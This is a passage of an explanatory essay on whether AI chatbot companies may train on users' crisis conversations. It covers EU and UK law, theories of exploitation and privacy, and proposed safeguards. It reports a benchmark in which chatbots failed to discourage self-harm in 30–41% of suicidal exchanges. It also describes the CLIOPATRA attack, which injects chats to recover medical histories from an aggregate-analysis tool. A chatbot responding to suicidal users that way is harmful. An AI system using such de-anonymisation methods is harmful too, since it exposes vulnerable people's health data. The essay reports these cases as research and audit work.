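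In a larger Italian case, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over ChatGPT, partly because of its legal basis for training. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard the appeal on 18 March 2026 and annulled the decision. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the court ruled on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The judgment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI may train on Ruth's chats.

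### The changes that aren't law yet

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital rules. Its changes to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but its changes to the GDPR are still a proposal. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027, and the two must then negotiate a final text.

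Under the Council's version, a new Article 88bis would confirm that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, and that people could still object. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems, the campaign group's founder, calls the text "digital expropriation" because he expects companies' profits to outweigh people's rights almost every time. *Digital Omnibus* (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), a statement from the board and the EU's own data protection supervisor, makes the milder criticism that the article is unnecessary because legitimate interests can already justify some training.

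Whether companies can train on crisis conversations depends more on a proposed exception to Article 9, which would let sensitive data remain in training sets if it is there only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that wasn't technically feasible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, the exception should apply only if the company doesn't aim to process sensitive data.

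The exception could favour companies that are less careful and have a less protective purpose. Suppose a company carefully selects 10,000 crisis conversations to train a suicide classifier. Because it aims to use health data, the exception wouldn't apply, and it would still need explicit consent or a research exception. Another company that trained its chatbot on everything, including those same 10,000 conversations, could argue that they were incidental and that the exception applied.

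The second company's position is weaker if it also scans chats for suicide risk. Its classifier would have found many of the conversations, so the company could hardly claim not to know about them, and the duty to delete them would arguably apply. A better classifier would leave the company with more to delete, which might tempt it not to scan at all. The board and the supervisor welcomed the exception's aim but asked lawmakers to clarify its scope and to require safeguards throughout a model's life.

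The Council also proposes treating coded data as not personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. If a therapy platform removed names, kept the key and sold the transcripts, the GDPR might not apply to the buyer. But it's debatable whether a buyer "can't" identify Ruth from the bakery fire when an AI agent can search the web. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council also supports a definition of scientific research, with exemptions from some duties. A broad definition could let a company describe product development as research without going through the ethics review that university researchers face.

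None of this is certain to pass as written. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb says Germany supported it. According to Cornelißen, Germany objected mainly because the text protected trade secrets too weakly, so its opposition may not help people like Ruth.

### Britain

When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept the GDPR in its own law, including purpose limitation and the special protection of health data. Ruth's message would have much the same legal status in Leeds as in Dublin. A British therapist or clinic also owes her a duty of confidence under case law.

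UK law has since moved away from the EU's in some respects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research to include commercial and privately funded work, as long as it can reasonably be described as scientific. It also recognises safeguarding vulnerable people as a legitimate interest that needs no balancing test. A chatbot company might rely on that to flag a user in danger, but it would have more trouble arguing that training a future model safeguards the person who wrote the message. Either use would still need an exception for health data. The Digital Omnibus won't apply in the UK, so a company could soon face different rules for the same message in Belfast and in Dublin.

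## When does using these conversations become exploitation?

Training on Ruth's message may be legal in one country and illegal in another, but the company treats her the same way in both. Critics often call this exploitation. The word needs a definition, because therapists also earn money from grief when they charge grieving clients.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. A builder who charges the usual price to rebuild a house after an arson profits from the owner's misfortune but doesn't exploit her. A person can also be exploited and still end up better off than with no deal at all. If someone sells a lost hiker a bottle of water in the desert for $1,000, he may save her life, and she may gladly pay, but he still takes unfair advantage of her thirst and leaves her worse off than if he had treated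 her fairly.

The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer concentrated on deals like this, in which both sides gain and both agree. He compared the price with what it would be in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side lacked information or faced undue pressure. At that price, neither takes special advantage of the other's poor judgement or desperate situation. The unfairness can't lie simply in who gains more. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she keeps 99.9% of what the two of them gain. Similarly, if a chatbot's reply stopped Ruth from killing herself, she would gain far more than the company, whatever it did with her words.

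### The same terms at noon and at 2.40 in the morning

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke applied a similar test to selling an anchor to the captain of a ship in distress. If anchors normally sell for £100, he argued, a merchant acts unjustly by charging the captain £5,000 because the captain has to pay it.

By this test, a free chatbot's training default looks better than one might expect. The company asks Ruth for the same thing it asks of a man planning a holiday, and her distress doesn't lead it to ask for more. But she gives up much more than he does under the same terms, and few users know the terms well enough to accept or reject them. Companies typically exclude the chats of business customers, who have lawyers and alternatives, from training. This hints at what informed buyers under no pressure would choose. Business customers also pay, however, so consumers may simply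 be providing data in exchange for a free service. That exchange would be easier to call fair if people knew they were making it.

The charge of exploitation is stronger when people get worse terms because they are distressed. If a suicide flag triggers the safety-flag exception, the company can train on Ruth's chat even though she refused, but it must still honor the refusal of the man planning his holiday. A safety project may need crisis conversations, so selecting them isn't necessarily unfair, but it is harder to justify taking away a choice that calmer users keep.

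Some philosophers think exploitation requires more than an unfair deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Benjamin Ferguson's proposal that exploiters must also believe, or be at fault for not believing, that their gains wrong the other person. A company whose classifier has flagged Ruth can't easily claim it didn't know she was distressed. The debate is still open, and Ferguson has since challenged the common view that exploitation is wrong because it is unfair, in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*.

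A therapy platform's client already pays for therapy, either herself or through an employer or insurer. If the platform also uses her transcripts to build a product, it benefits from her a second time, in a way she may not know about. She can't easily leave, because she would lose a therapist who knows her. In a fairer market, she might get a discount for allowing training, but she can't ask for one if she doesn't know that her transcripts are used this way.

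A charity may gain only a better service, as with the triage that boyd defended. But a texter in danger has few alternatives, and the Loris licence shows that a charity can also be looking for income. The philosopher Robert Goodin sees exploitation as a failure to protect the vulnerable, whatever made them vulnerable. On that view, a crisis line has less excuse than a software company, because its purpose is to protect vulnerable people.

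Companies have a good reply to all this, but it may not cover Ruth's case. They can argue that because a company is free to offer her nothing, offering help in return for data is no worse if she agrees and ends up better off. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim, and most who write about exploitation doubt it. Even its defenders apply it only to deals that are consensual, benefit both sides and place no burden on others. Ruth's consent is doubtful, and her sister bears some of the risk. OpenAI also lets people refuse training and keep using ChatGPT, so the realistic alternative is help without training.

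### Does Ruth owe her message to others?

Some bioethicists would ask instead whether Ruth is entitled to refuse. *An ethics framework for a learning health care system* (Faden, Kass and colleagues, 2013) argues that hospitals and clinics should learn continuously from the care they give. Its framework abandons the sharp line between research and practice that has dominated American research ethics since the 1970s. Tom Beauchamp, a co-author, was a chief architect of the Belmont Report, according to the Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013).

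"An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System" sets out seven obligations. Six fall on professionals and institutions, including duties to respect patients, spare them extra risks and reduce unjust inequalities. The seventh requires patients to contribute to learning. The paper argues that patients owe a proportionate return because they benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients. Paying their bills doesn't meet this duty, because money can't replace the information that only patients can supply. The duty would probably cover a review of de-identified records if the review was likely to improve care and the data was secure, but it wouldn't cover a trial of an experimental device.

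Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, reach a similar conclusion from Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone passing should wade in to save the child, because muddy clothes are a trivial sacrifice. They extend this duty of easy rescue to groups, arguing that each person ought to act when doing so requires little of them and the combined actions greatly benefit others. For example, if everyone could end a blood shortage by each posting a few millilitres of blood, everyone should.

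Letting people refuse can also ruin the research. When a cancer registry in Hamburg began to require consent, registrations fell by 70% and research on the registry stopped. If Ruth's message could help a model recognise someone else who feels like a burden, and she would give up almost nothing by letting it be used, her refusal might seem as hard to excuse as leaving the child in the pond. Whether the comparison holds depends on whether she gives up little, the public benefits and she gets a fair return.

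#### The cost

Porsdam Mann and colleagues estimate that breaches at American healthcare providers expose the records of about 0.02% of the population each year, or 1 person in 5,000. They call this a very rough figure and compare it with the risk of side effects from vaccines. The estimate excludes data-management companies, which were responsible for most of the exposed records. Their numbers give about 1 person in 300 when those companies are included, which matters here because a chatbot company resembles a data-management company more than a clinic.

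They also argue that research adds little risk because hospitals keep the records anyway. That argument doesn't hold for Claude, because conversations can be stored about 60 times as long if the user allows training.

In their own framework, they are cautious about people like Ruth. They accept that a breach of mental health data is more likely to cause harm, and say that research on suicide attempts, for example, might exceed minimal risk. In such cases, they would have researchers ask for consent where practicable, unless the researchers can reduce the risk, perhaps by working in a secure facility from which nobody can remove data. A classifier that stays on a company's servers could come close to that standard, but a public chatbot couldn't, because the company gives millions of people access to the model and whatever it has memorised.

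#### The benefit and the return

Before allowing any use, Porsdam Mann and colleagues would first ask whether the research is likely to have significant public value, and then whether existing data would be enough. A developer would therefore have to explain why it needs Ruth's conversation when clinicians can write conversations for training. Faden and colleagues say institutions should tell patients what they learned and how care improved. If a company keeps its findings secret, they can't help a suicidal person who uses a rival's chatbot.

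Reciprocity also requires everyone to share the burden. Business customers benefit from models trained on consumers' chats but typically contribute none of their own. If users have a duty to contribute, companies have excused many of those most able to do so.

Even if people have a duty to contribute their data, a company isn't automatically entitled to take it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues compare contributing data to paying taxes and serving on juries, but governments impose those burdens and answer to voters. Their proposal would have a public authority decide on riskier research, and it would compensate people harmed by a breach without making them prove fault. A default setting in a chatbot provides neither public oversight nor compensation.

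The duty is controversial. Rulli and Millum (2014) find large gaps in bioethicists' understanding of how strong the duty to rescue is, what it covers and what justifies it. Commentaries published with Faden and colleagues' framework also raised concerns about obliging patients to take part. The argument is still a good reason for Ruth to agree to a safety project that protects her well, but it is a much weaker reason for a company to stop asking for consent.

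### What Ruth was asking for

The case against training starts from the fact that Ruth sent her message to get help. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that the norms of the setting in which someone shares information still apply when it moves elsewhere. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) points out that patients accept that a doctor may consult a specialist about them, but would be shocked if the doctor sold their information to a marketing company. On this theory, privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately, so people who share a secret can still have a claim over where it goes next.

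*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow of information by five features. The last, the transmission principle, is the condition under which information passes from one party to another, such as "in confidence" or "for sale".

| Feature | Ruth asks for help | A contractor rates the reply | The company trains its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ruth and her sister | The same | The same |
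| Sender | Ruth | The company | No new sender |
| Recipient | The company | The contractor | No new recipient |
| Type of information | Grief and possible suicidal thoughts | The same, without her username | The same |
| Transmission principle | To get a reply, and as she asked, in confidence | Under a work contract | No new transmission |

The last column shows a weakness in the theory. When a company trains its own model on Ruth's message, the message may not reach anyone new, so the five features could fail to capture the change she would care about most. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded by her colleague Anupam Datta's suggestion to add a sixth feature, use. Adding it makes the change obvious, because the company has used a request for help to build a product.

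A new flow of information that breaks an established norm may still be justified. Nissenbaum would ask whose interests it serves, whether it respects values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Health care exists partly to prevent disease, so doctors may sometimes report an infection against a patient's wishes. A company could make a similar case for training a suicide classifier. Advertising would be harder to defend, because patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid care. About one in six patients say they have done such things to protect their privacy, according to research that Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite.

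A company might object that Ruth wasn't in a clinic but was using a product that people also use for recipes, and that its terms mentioned training. But Nissenbaum argues that going online doesn't create a separate setting with its own rules. Someone who banks online is still banking, and by the same reasoning someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is still seeking help.

The reply is convincing about what Ruth was doing, but it doesn't establish what a chatbot company owes her. Doctors have had a duty of secrecy for centuries, while people have confided in chatbots like these for only a few years. If companies train by default for long enough, users may come to expect it, and Nissenbaum's theory starts with a presumption in favor of established norms. She acknowledges the criticism that norms often survive because they suit the powerful. People can use her three questions to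 challenge such a norm, but they will disagree about the answers.

### Wronged without being harmed

Suppose a company uses Ruth's conversation to train a model that writes advertisements lonely people find hard to ignore. Nobody recognises her, she loses no money and she never finds out.

The company may still have wronged her. Wood (1995) argues in *Exploitation* that we find it shameful to use people by taking advantage of their vulnerability, and degrading when others do it to us. A therapist who entertained strangers abroad by describing a client's session would betray her, even if the therapist left out her name and she never heard about it. If she did find out, she would be angry about what the therapist had done, not only about the pain of learning it.

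One could object that a wrong nobody feels can't count for much against a suicidal person's life, and this is persuasive if the company is training a classifier that does save lives. Ruth might even be proud to have helped. But the objection doesn't justify the advertisements, which would use her loneliness against people like her. And if she had refused, she would still have a complaint even if the project did some good, because the company would have overridden her decision.

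### What people say they would accept

A use is harder to call a betrayal if most people in Ruth's position would welcome it. But no published survey appears to have asked the same people whether they would accept different users and purposes for one mental health conversation. The closest figures come from two separate surveys. About nine in ten NHS users were willing to share mental health data with researchers, while fewer than three in ten American adults accepted AI training by chatbot companies.

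The pattern may mean that people trust researchers more than companies, but the surveys also differ in country, wording and kind of data, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

People also answer differently once they know more. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a 2013 review in which 11 of 13 studies found that the public understood little about how others use their medical data. People generally wanted researchers to ask for consent, and became more positive when someone explained the benefits. A company could respond by explaining itself better, but an explanation that covers only the benefits is closer to advertising, and the approval it wins is weak evidence that the deal is fair.

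A better survey would use vignettes, short descriptions that vary one detail at a time. Nissenbaum cites two large studies of this kind, in which people's judgements about privacy depended on all five features of a flow. Researchers could describe a message like Ruth's in 12 versions, combining three recipients (a chatbot company, a therapy platform or a crisis line) with four purposes (a suicide classifier, published research, a general chatbot or advertising). The survey should include people who have been through a crisis, because their answers might differ from everyone else's. A large majority in favour still wouldn't settle what a company may do to those who object.

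### Advertisements that draw on past chats

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans. Christakis found that the company personalised the ads by default and, if users also had memory turned on, used their past chats and stored memories to choose ads. So if Ruth wrote about her mother on Tuesday, that conversation could in principle influence the ad she saw when she asked for a soup recipe on Thursday.

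In *Advertising to the distressed*, Gross and van Kolfschooten warn that someone who discusses insomnia or anxiety may later see ads for sleep supplements or expensive therapy apps, and someone worried about their body may see ads for cosmetic procedures. They don't document a case of this happening. Of the policies they cite, Character.AI's mentions tailored advertising, but the passage they quote from OpenAI's describes sharing data with vendors and service providers, not advertisers. They also say Grok has run ads since August 2025, which conflicts with Christakis's finding that the providers other than OpenAI presented their consumer chats as ad-free.

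All five companies that Christakis studied promise in some form not to sell users' data, and he considers the promises genuine. But a company can keep that promise and still make money from what Ruth wrote, because an advertiser can pay to reach grieving people without seeing their messages.

An advertisement can reach a distressed person without exploiting her. One for a free bereavement group might be the most useful thing on her screen. But as in Locke's example of the anchor, a seller exploits Ruth if he reaches her because she is sleepless and frightened, and charges her more than she would pay on a better day. A company that trained a model to predict which ads people click could end up doing this without anyone intending it, since the model might learn that people buy more at their worst moments.

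### Fifty dollars for a session

If the problem is that people get too little in return, companies could pay them. A website once offered people in therapy $50 to upload 45 minutes of clear audio from a session. WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* reports that nobody seemed to know who was behind it. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist who chaired the American Psychological Association's committee on mental health technology, assumed the buyer was training a language model, but nobody has confirmed this. The story is undated, but it places the offer "last spring" and describes Apple as introducing Apple Intelligence, so the offer probably dates from about 2024.

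Payment had some advantages over a default setting. Clients knew that someone wanted their sessions, had to act before anyone could use them, and got a definite sum in return. At $50 each, 10,000 sessions would cost $500,000, which large companies could probably afford.

But paying clients didn't resolve Jackson's concerns. Clients recorded their therapists without telling them and sold both sides of the conversation. The website didn't explain how the buyer would use the audio. Jackson had recorded sessions herself as a student, but those clients had agreed to specific conditions, and only therapists in training could hear the anonymised recordings. As far as the story shows, those clients were treated better even though they weren't paid.

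Payment can also make matters worse. Critics of commercial surrogacy, in which a woman is paid to carry a child for others, object that surrogates in poorer countries sometimes earn only a tenth of what American surrogates do. A company could similarly buy crisis conversations wherever people need money most. Higher pay would be fairer, but it would also make the offer harder to refuse for someone behind on rent. She might record a therapy session she would rather keep private, or hold back during it because a buyer will be listening.

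Others object to any payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the view that women's reproductive labour isn't the kind of thing anyone should sell, and someone could say the same of a confession of suicidal thoughts. On that view, it might be fine for Ruth to donate her message to a project that helps others, as people donate blood, but paying her would change what the gift meant. That seems too strict as a general rule, since people sell memoirs about their worst years and few readers think the sale degrades the writer. Memoirists differ from distressed users, though, because they usually write after the crisis and decide what to leave out.

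### Who gets the better product?

People can also get better help in return. I. Glenn Cohen, a bioethicist at Harvard, told WHYY that automation could widen access to mental health care because therapists are expensive and have long waiting lists, although he thought most of the technology wasn't ready at the time. If a free chatbot learns from Ruth's conversation and then answers the next person better, people who can't afford therapy may gain most, which is a point in favour of free chatbots over products that only subscribers can use.

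A therapy platform may give its clients much less in return. Suppose a client loses her job, and with it the insurance that paid for her sessions. If the platform trained a chatbot on its archive and charges for access to the chatbot, she may be unable to afford a product her messages helped to build. Faden and colleagues say institutions should check in advance whether a project will mainly benefit people who are already well off and, if so, redesign it if they can. They give the example of projects that depend on internet access at home.

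Price also affects how much privacy users of the same chatbot have. OpenAI trains on free ChatGPT users' chats by default and may show them ads, but it typically doesn't train on chats from business accounts. Both groups use models that consumers' conversations may have improved. The users who pay least therefore give up the most privacy, including some who chose a chatbot because they couldn't afford a therapist.

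Banning an unfair deal doesn't remove the need that led someone to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Wood with warning that a ban can leave vulnerable people even worse off, and with proposing instead to give them enough that they no longer need the deal. If Ruth could afford a therapist, or reach a person at 2.40 in the morning who kept no transcript, she could turn down a chatbot's terms without giving up help.

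## What safeguards would let models learn from distress fairly?

Most people in Ruth's position will keep using a free chatbot, so the limits its company accepts matter a lot. Fair safeguards would protect what she wrote while still letting developers find out when a chatbot fails someone like her. The main proposals balance these aims differently.

| Proposal | What it protects | What safety knowledge it gives up | Has anyone tried it? |
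|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed Mode | Keeps the most sensitive chats from trainers, advertisers and most staff | Failures that automated checks miss | Not as a whole, though some of the technology exists |
| Separate permissions | Lets a user allow one use and refuse another | Chats from people who refuse or never answer | Only in part |
| Asking after the crisis | Lets her decide when she is well | People who stay unwell, can't be reached or have died | Apparently not by a chatbot company |
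| Donation | Leaves the first move to users or their families | Large, representative samples | Yes, for research and testing |
| Review boards and panels | Can stop uses that distressed people would resent | Time, and any useful project the board rejects | Yes, at Crisis Text Line, with gaps |
| Data trust | Takes the decision away from the company | Quick access | Apparently not for crisis conversations |
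| Aggregate analysis | Shows analysts patterns instead of transcripts | Rare cases and exact wording | Yes, at Anthropic |

### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes a clearly labelled section of a chatbot, such as "Health & Wellbeing – Sealed Mode". The company would not train on conversations there, show ads beside them or use them to choose ads elsewhere. It would delete them quickly, and staff would not read random samples to check quality. With the user's permission, the chatbot could remember their conditions and medicines, but only inside this section. A temporary chat, by contrast, forgets everything, and companies rarely promise to keep it out of routine review.

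Technology could enforce some of this. Christakis points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests on secure hardware and stores nothing afterwards, and to a Meta system that runs AI features on WhatsApp messages without letting WhatsApp read them. Both work for large numbers of consumers, but neither is a service for people in crisis.

Christakis expects critics to say that people would use Sealed Mode to hide abuse. He suggests that the chatbot could refuse unrelated requests, and automated checks could still send a conversation to a human reviewer if someone seemed about to harm themselves.

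This doesn't deal with the chatbot's own failures. An automated check reports only the danger it detects, so the cases it misses would stay sealed. Slingshot found the 80 conversations that its suicide classifier had missed only because it checked chats the classifier hadn't flagged. Sealed Mode would rule out such sampling. A company could audit only the chats of users who had agreed to it, as Slingshot did. But the people who most want secrecy may also be the most guarded about suicide, and the company would learn least about how its chatbot treats them.

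Ruth might also never enter Sealed Mode, because at 2.40 in the morning she isn't looking for a health section. The company could offer to move the conversation there when its classifier flags her, but people the classifier misses wouldn't get the offer.

### Separate permissions

With Christakis's separate controls for analytics, safety and training, a feedback click could no longer override a user's refusal of training without their knowledge. Evaluation arguably needs its own control too, so that Ruth could let the company scan her conversations for danger and use them to test its chatbot, but not to train it.

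Companies can already handle choices this specific. When Anthropic interviews users for its studies, it may share their answers with outside researchers or journalists, consistent with the choices users make during the session. But those users know they are in a study. Settings that Ruth has never seen would protect her only if they were all off by default, and then the company would get few conversations unless it asked users for them.

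### Donation by users and families

In a donation scheme, a company or researcher gets data only when someone offers it. OurDataHelps, an early example, collects data for suicide prevention research. The Mighty (2016) reported at the scheme's launch that donors could link their social media accounts and fill in a short survey in under five minutes. Glen Coppersmith, whose company built the scheme, compared it to organ donation. The comparison is imperfect because donated data can include information about other people, such as the donor's family. *OurDataHelps*, a later description of the project, adds fitness trackers and other wearable sensors as sources.

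Researchers have also collected chatbot conversations this way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The users or their relatives provided the logs, which included 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

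In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned 18 of these people's conversations into a test. They gave chatbots part of a conversation and scored the next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. This rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. The donated conversations therefore revealed a weakness that a short test would have understated.

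But the researchers published only extracts of up to about 20 messages, because they couldn't reliably de-identify longer ones. Other developers can't use the public data to repeat the part of the study that showed this weakness. A developer could also train on the public extracts, even though the researchers built them for testing.

Controlled access avoids some of this. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a study of 185 reports of harm, withholds what people wrote, but researchers can request the coded data under a formal agreement. Georgia Tech's *CANDOR*, a portal for donating social media data, keeps donations on the university's servers for authorised researchers. Donors first request their own data from the platform, using their GDPR rights. A chatbot user could similarly export her conversations and give them to researchers the company didn't choose.

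Bereaved families can also donate a dead relative's data to the Black Box Project, run by the American charity Stop Soldier Suicide. The charity's *Black Box Project White Paper* (2025) promises to treat the data with "reverence" and tells families that taking part turns them "from bereaved into builders of hope". Some may find that comforting, but it is a powerful appeal to people who may be in severe grief.

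It also isn't clear that a family has the right to decide. Ruth asked the chatbot not to tell anyone. If she died, her sister might have to read that message before donating it, and would learn that Ruth had thought her sister would be better off without her.

When Homiar, Mosser and colleagues considered asking people with experience of suicidal thoughts to donate their search histories, they found little guidance on how to run such a scheme. Sleigh notes in *Experiences of donating personal data to mental health research* that few researchers had studied donors' motives and concerns.

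### Who should decide?

Crisis Text Line's ethics committee examined university projects closely but had no say over Loris. An independent board would therefore need to approve commercial uses as well as research before the company could proceed.

People who have been through a crisis could tell such a board things its academics might not know, such as whether an email a month later would feel kind or intrusive. But they don't all agree, and those well enough to join a panel may not speak for those who aren't. They can also do practical work. The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people whom AI has harmed emotionally, gave Moore and colleagues some of the logs. With each person's consent, it had identifiers removed before the researchers saw anything.

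A data trust would go further by giving the conversations, or the right to license them, to a separate organisation with a legal duty to act for the people who wrote them. A chatbot company would have to apply to the trust for access. The trust could allow the data to be used for a suicide classifier but not for an advertising model, and could require the company to publish its results. When Crisis Text Line shared data with Loris, no separate organisation of this kind controlled access.

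A trust would also create another copy of the conversations that hackers could steal or courts could demand. It would need funding, and if that came from licence fees, the trust might face the same financial pressure that led Crisis Text Line's board to Loris. It could limit which models a company trained, but it couldn't make the company remove her words from a model it had already trained.

### Learning from patterns

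A company can learn something from Ruth's conversation without training on it or showing it to an analyst. Anthropic does this with a tool it first called Clio and now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, without including private details. For Ruth, it might write "The user sought comfort after a bereavement."
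2. Software groups similar answers together.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
5. Claude checks these descriptions, and the system removes any that still contain private information.

Analysts then see the descriptions and the size of each group. Tamkin and colleagues tested the process on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. A language model made these judgements, but it had scored 98% on a separate test of recognising private information.

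The minimum group size has varied. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), a study of Claude's use at work, left out tasks with fewer than five accounts or 15 conversations. *Clio* (Willison, 2024), a blog post about the tool, gives the goal as at least 1,000 users per group. A higher minimum protects people better but leaves out more cases of unusual distress. Almost any minimum would exclude the Ash user who invented a private code for suicidal thoughts.

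Anthropic can still act on what the tool finds. Willison quotes a member of its team on topics where Claude refused too many requests. To fix this, the company hired people to write examples on those topics and generated synthetic ones, rather than training on the users' conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also used the tool to find that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The same method might show that a suicide classifier keeps flagging song lyrics, and clinicians could then write examples to correct it.

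The tool can also measure how common a problem is. Sharma and colleagues used it on 1.5 million Claude conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300.

### What the patterns can get wrong

Emotions are harder to measure than topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that such conversations typically ended slightly more positively than they began. But Claude rated them under instructions to judge only the feeling a user expressed and ignore the subject. The instructions included "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. A conversation in which a user grew calm after deciding to die could therefore be rated as ending more positively than it began.

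Analysts can't easily catch such mistakes because they can't read the conversations. Anthropic checked some of its other labels by having people read 100 chats that users had chosen to share, so even aggregate analysis required people to read some transcripts.

Anthropic gave similar warnings after a 2026 pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that descriptions can make harms sound worse than they were and that the original accuracy figures don't cover judgements about users' emotional state. The company removed all results for one question from the Oxford data because it suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading groups.

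The privacy protection has weaknesses too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio using invented medical chats. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the chats, with almost no false results. The attack requires the attacker to add their own conversations to the data. Anthropic considers that possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, partly because it publishes a sample's dates only after the study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances could learn about a study in advance.

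*Urania* (2025) describes a similar tool that uses differential privacy, so its protection doesn't depend on a language model leaving out private details. In tests cited by *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026), evaluators preferred the tool's summaries to those of a version without differential privacy.

The protections also depend on why Anthropic runs the tool. For research, Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that employees get no access to raw conversations. Tamkin and colleagues report that for safety investigations, the company drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. These looser rules make sense for catching a network of spammers, but someone in Ruth's position would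 want to know which rules applied to her.

### How could an outsider check?

Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results of the 2026 pilot. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic promised much higher minimum group sizes.

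That audit tested whether published descriptions exposed anyone. It didn't cover Anthropic's internal use of the tool or its wider handling of users' data, so Ruth can't use the audit to find out whether the company respected her refusal to let it train on her chats.

An auditor could test whether a company honors opt-outs by opening ordinary accounts, opting out of training, and writing invented crisis conversations that contain distinctive phrases. The auditor would then search the company's training data for those phrases, which would require access to the data and not just to the finished model. If the company wrongly included 1% of opted-out conversations, an auditor who wrote 300 test conversations would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The auditor could also press thumbs-up in some test accounts to see whether that cancelled the opt-out.

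Companies could also publish how many crisis conversations they flagged, let staff read, used in tests and trained on, and how many of these came from people who had refused training. If an auditor confirmed that the last figure was zero, that would settle whether a suicide flag can override a refusal. Christakis suggests giving each user similar information, either through a notice when a conversation goes to a human reviewer or through a log. A log may be better for distressed users, who could open it when they felt ready.

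Outside researchers can provide another check, but only if the company gives them access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that the company could review the pilot studies only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. That gave the researchers independence over their findings. However, Anthropic chose the three groups, partly because it already knew them, and found the pilot slow and expensive to run.

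Regulators can demand answers from reluctant companies, as Italy's Garante did when it asked Replika's owner about its training data. For Sealed Mode, Christakis considers a company's own declaration, a technical standard and official certification. A declaration is quickest but hardest to verify, while certification is the most credible but may not keep up with changes to the product. He doesn't choose between them, but insists on some independent check. Inspectors could usually examine access logs and lists of training data, so that another stranger wouldn't have to read users' chats.

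### Ruth's conversation under a combined arrangement

Suppose Ruth returns one Friday night and writes that she wants to die. She refused training when she opened her account. After an hour she presses thumbs-up under a comforting reply. A company that combined these safeguards might do the following:

| When | What happens | Where people could reasonably disagree |
|---|---|---|
| That night | A classifier flags the chat and a helpline appears. A trained reviewer reads the chat only if the danger looks immediate. | Whether the company may scan without permission, and how serious the danger must be before a stranger reads it |
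| Days 1–14 | The safety team keeps a locked copy to check how the chatbot responded, then deletes it. Ruth's own chat history stays as it was. | Whether two weeks is too long for her privacy or too short to find a failure |
| Days 1–14 | The company keeps her chat and thumbs-up out of preference training. | Whether ignoring her feedback makes the chatbot worse for people like her |
| Days 1–14 | An aggregate tool counts the chat as one of thousands about grief. | Whether refusing training should also mean refusing this |
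| Day 30 | Ruth gets a general invitation to donate past chats. Random users whom the classifier didn't flag get it too. | Whether to ask someone who has already refused, or who may still be unwell |
| If she accepts | She chooses the chat, deletes any lines she likes and ticks separate boxes for testing, a suicide classifier and chatbot training. | Whether she may donate what she wrote about her sister |
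| Afterwards | A data trust holds the donated chat and decides which projects may use it. | Whether outside control is worth the risk of another copy |

Ruth would donate the chat from her own history, so the company wouldn't need to keep its safety copy while she decided. If she had deleted the chat, there would be nothing to donate. If she didn't answer, the company would treat that as a refusal.

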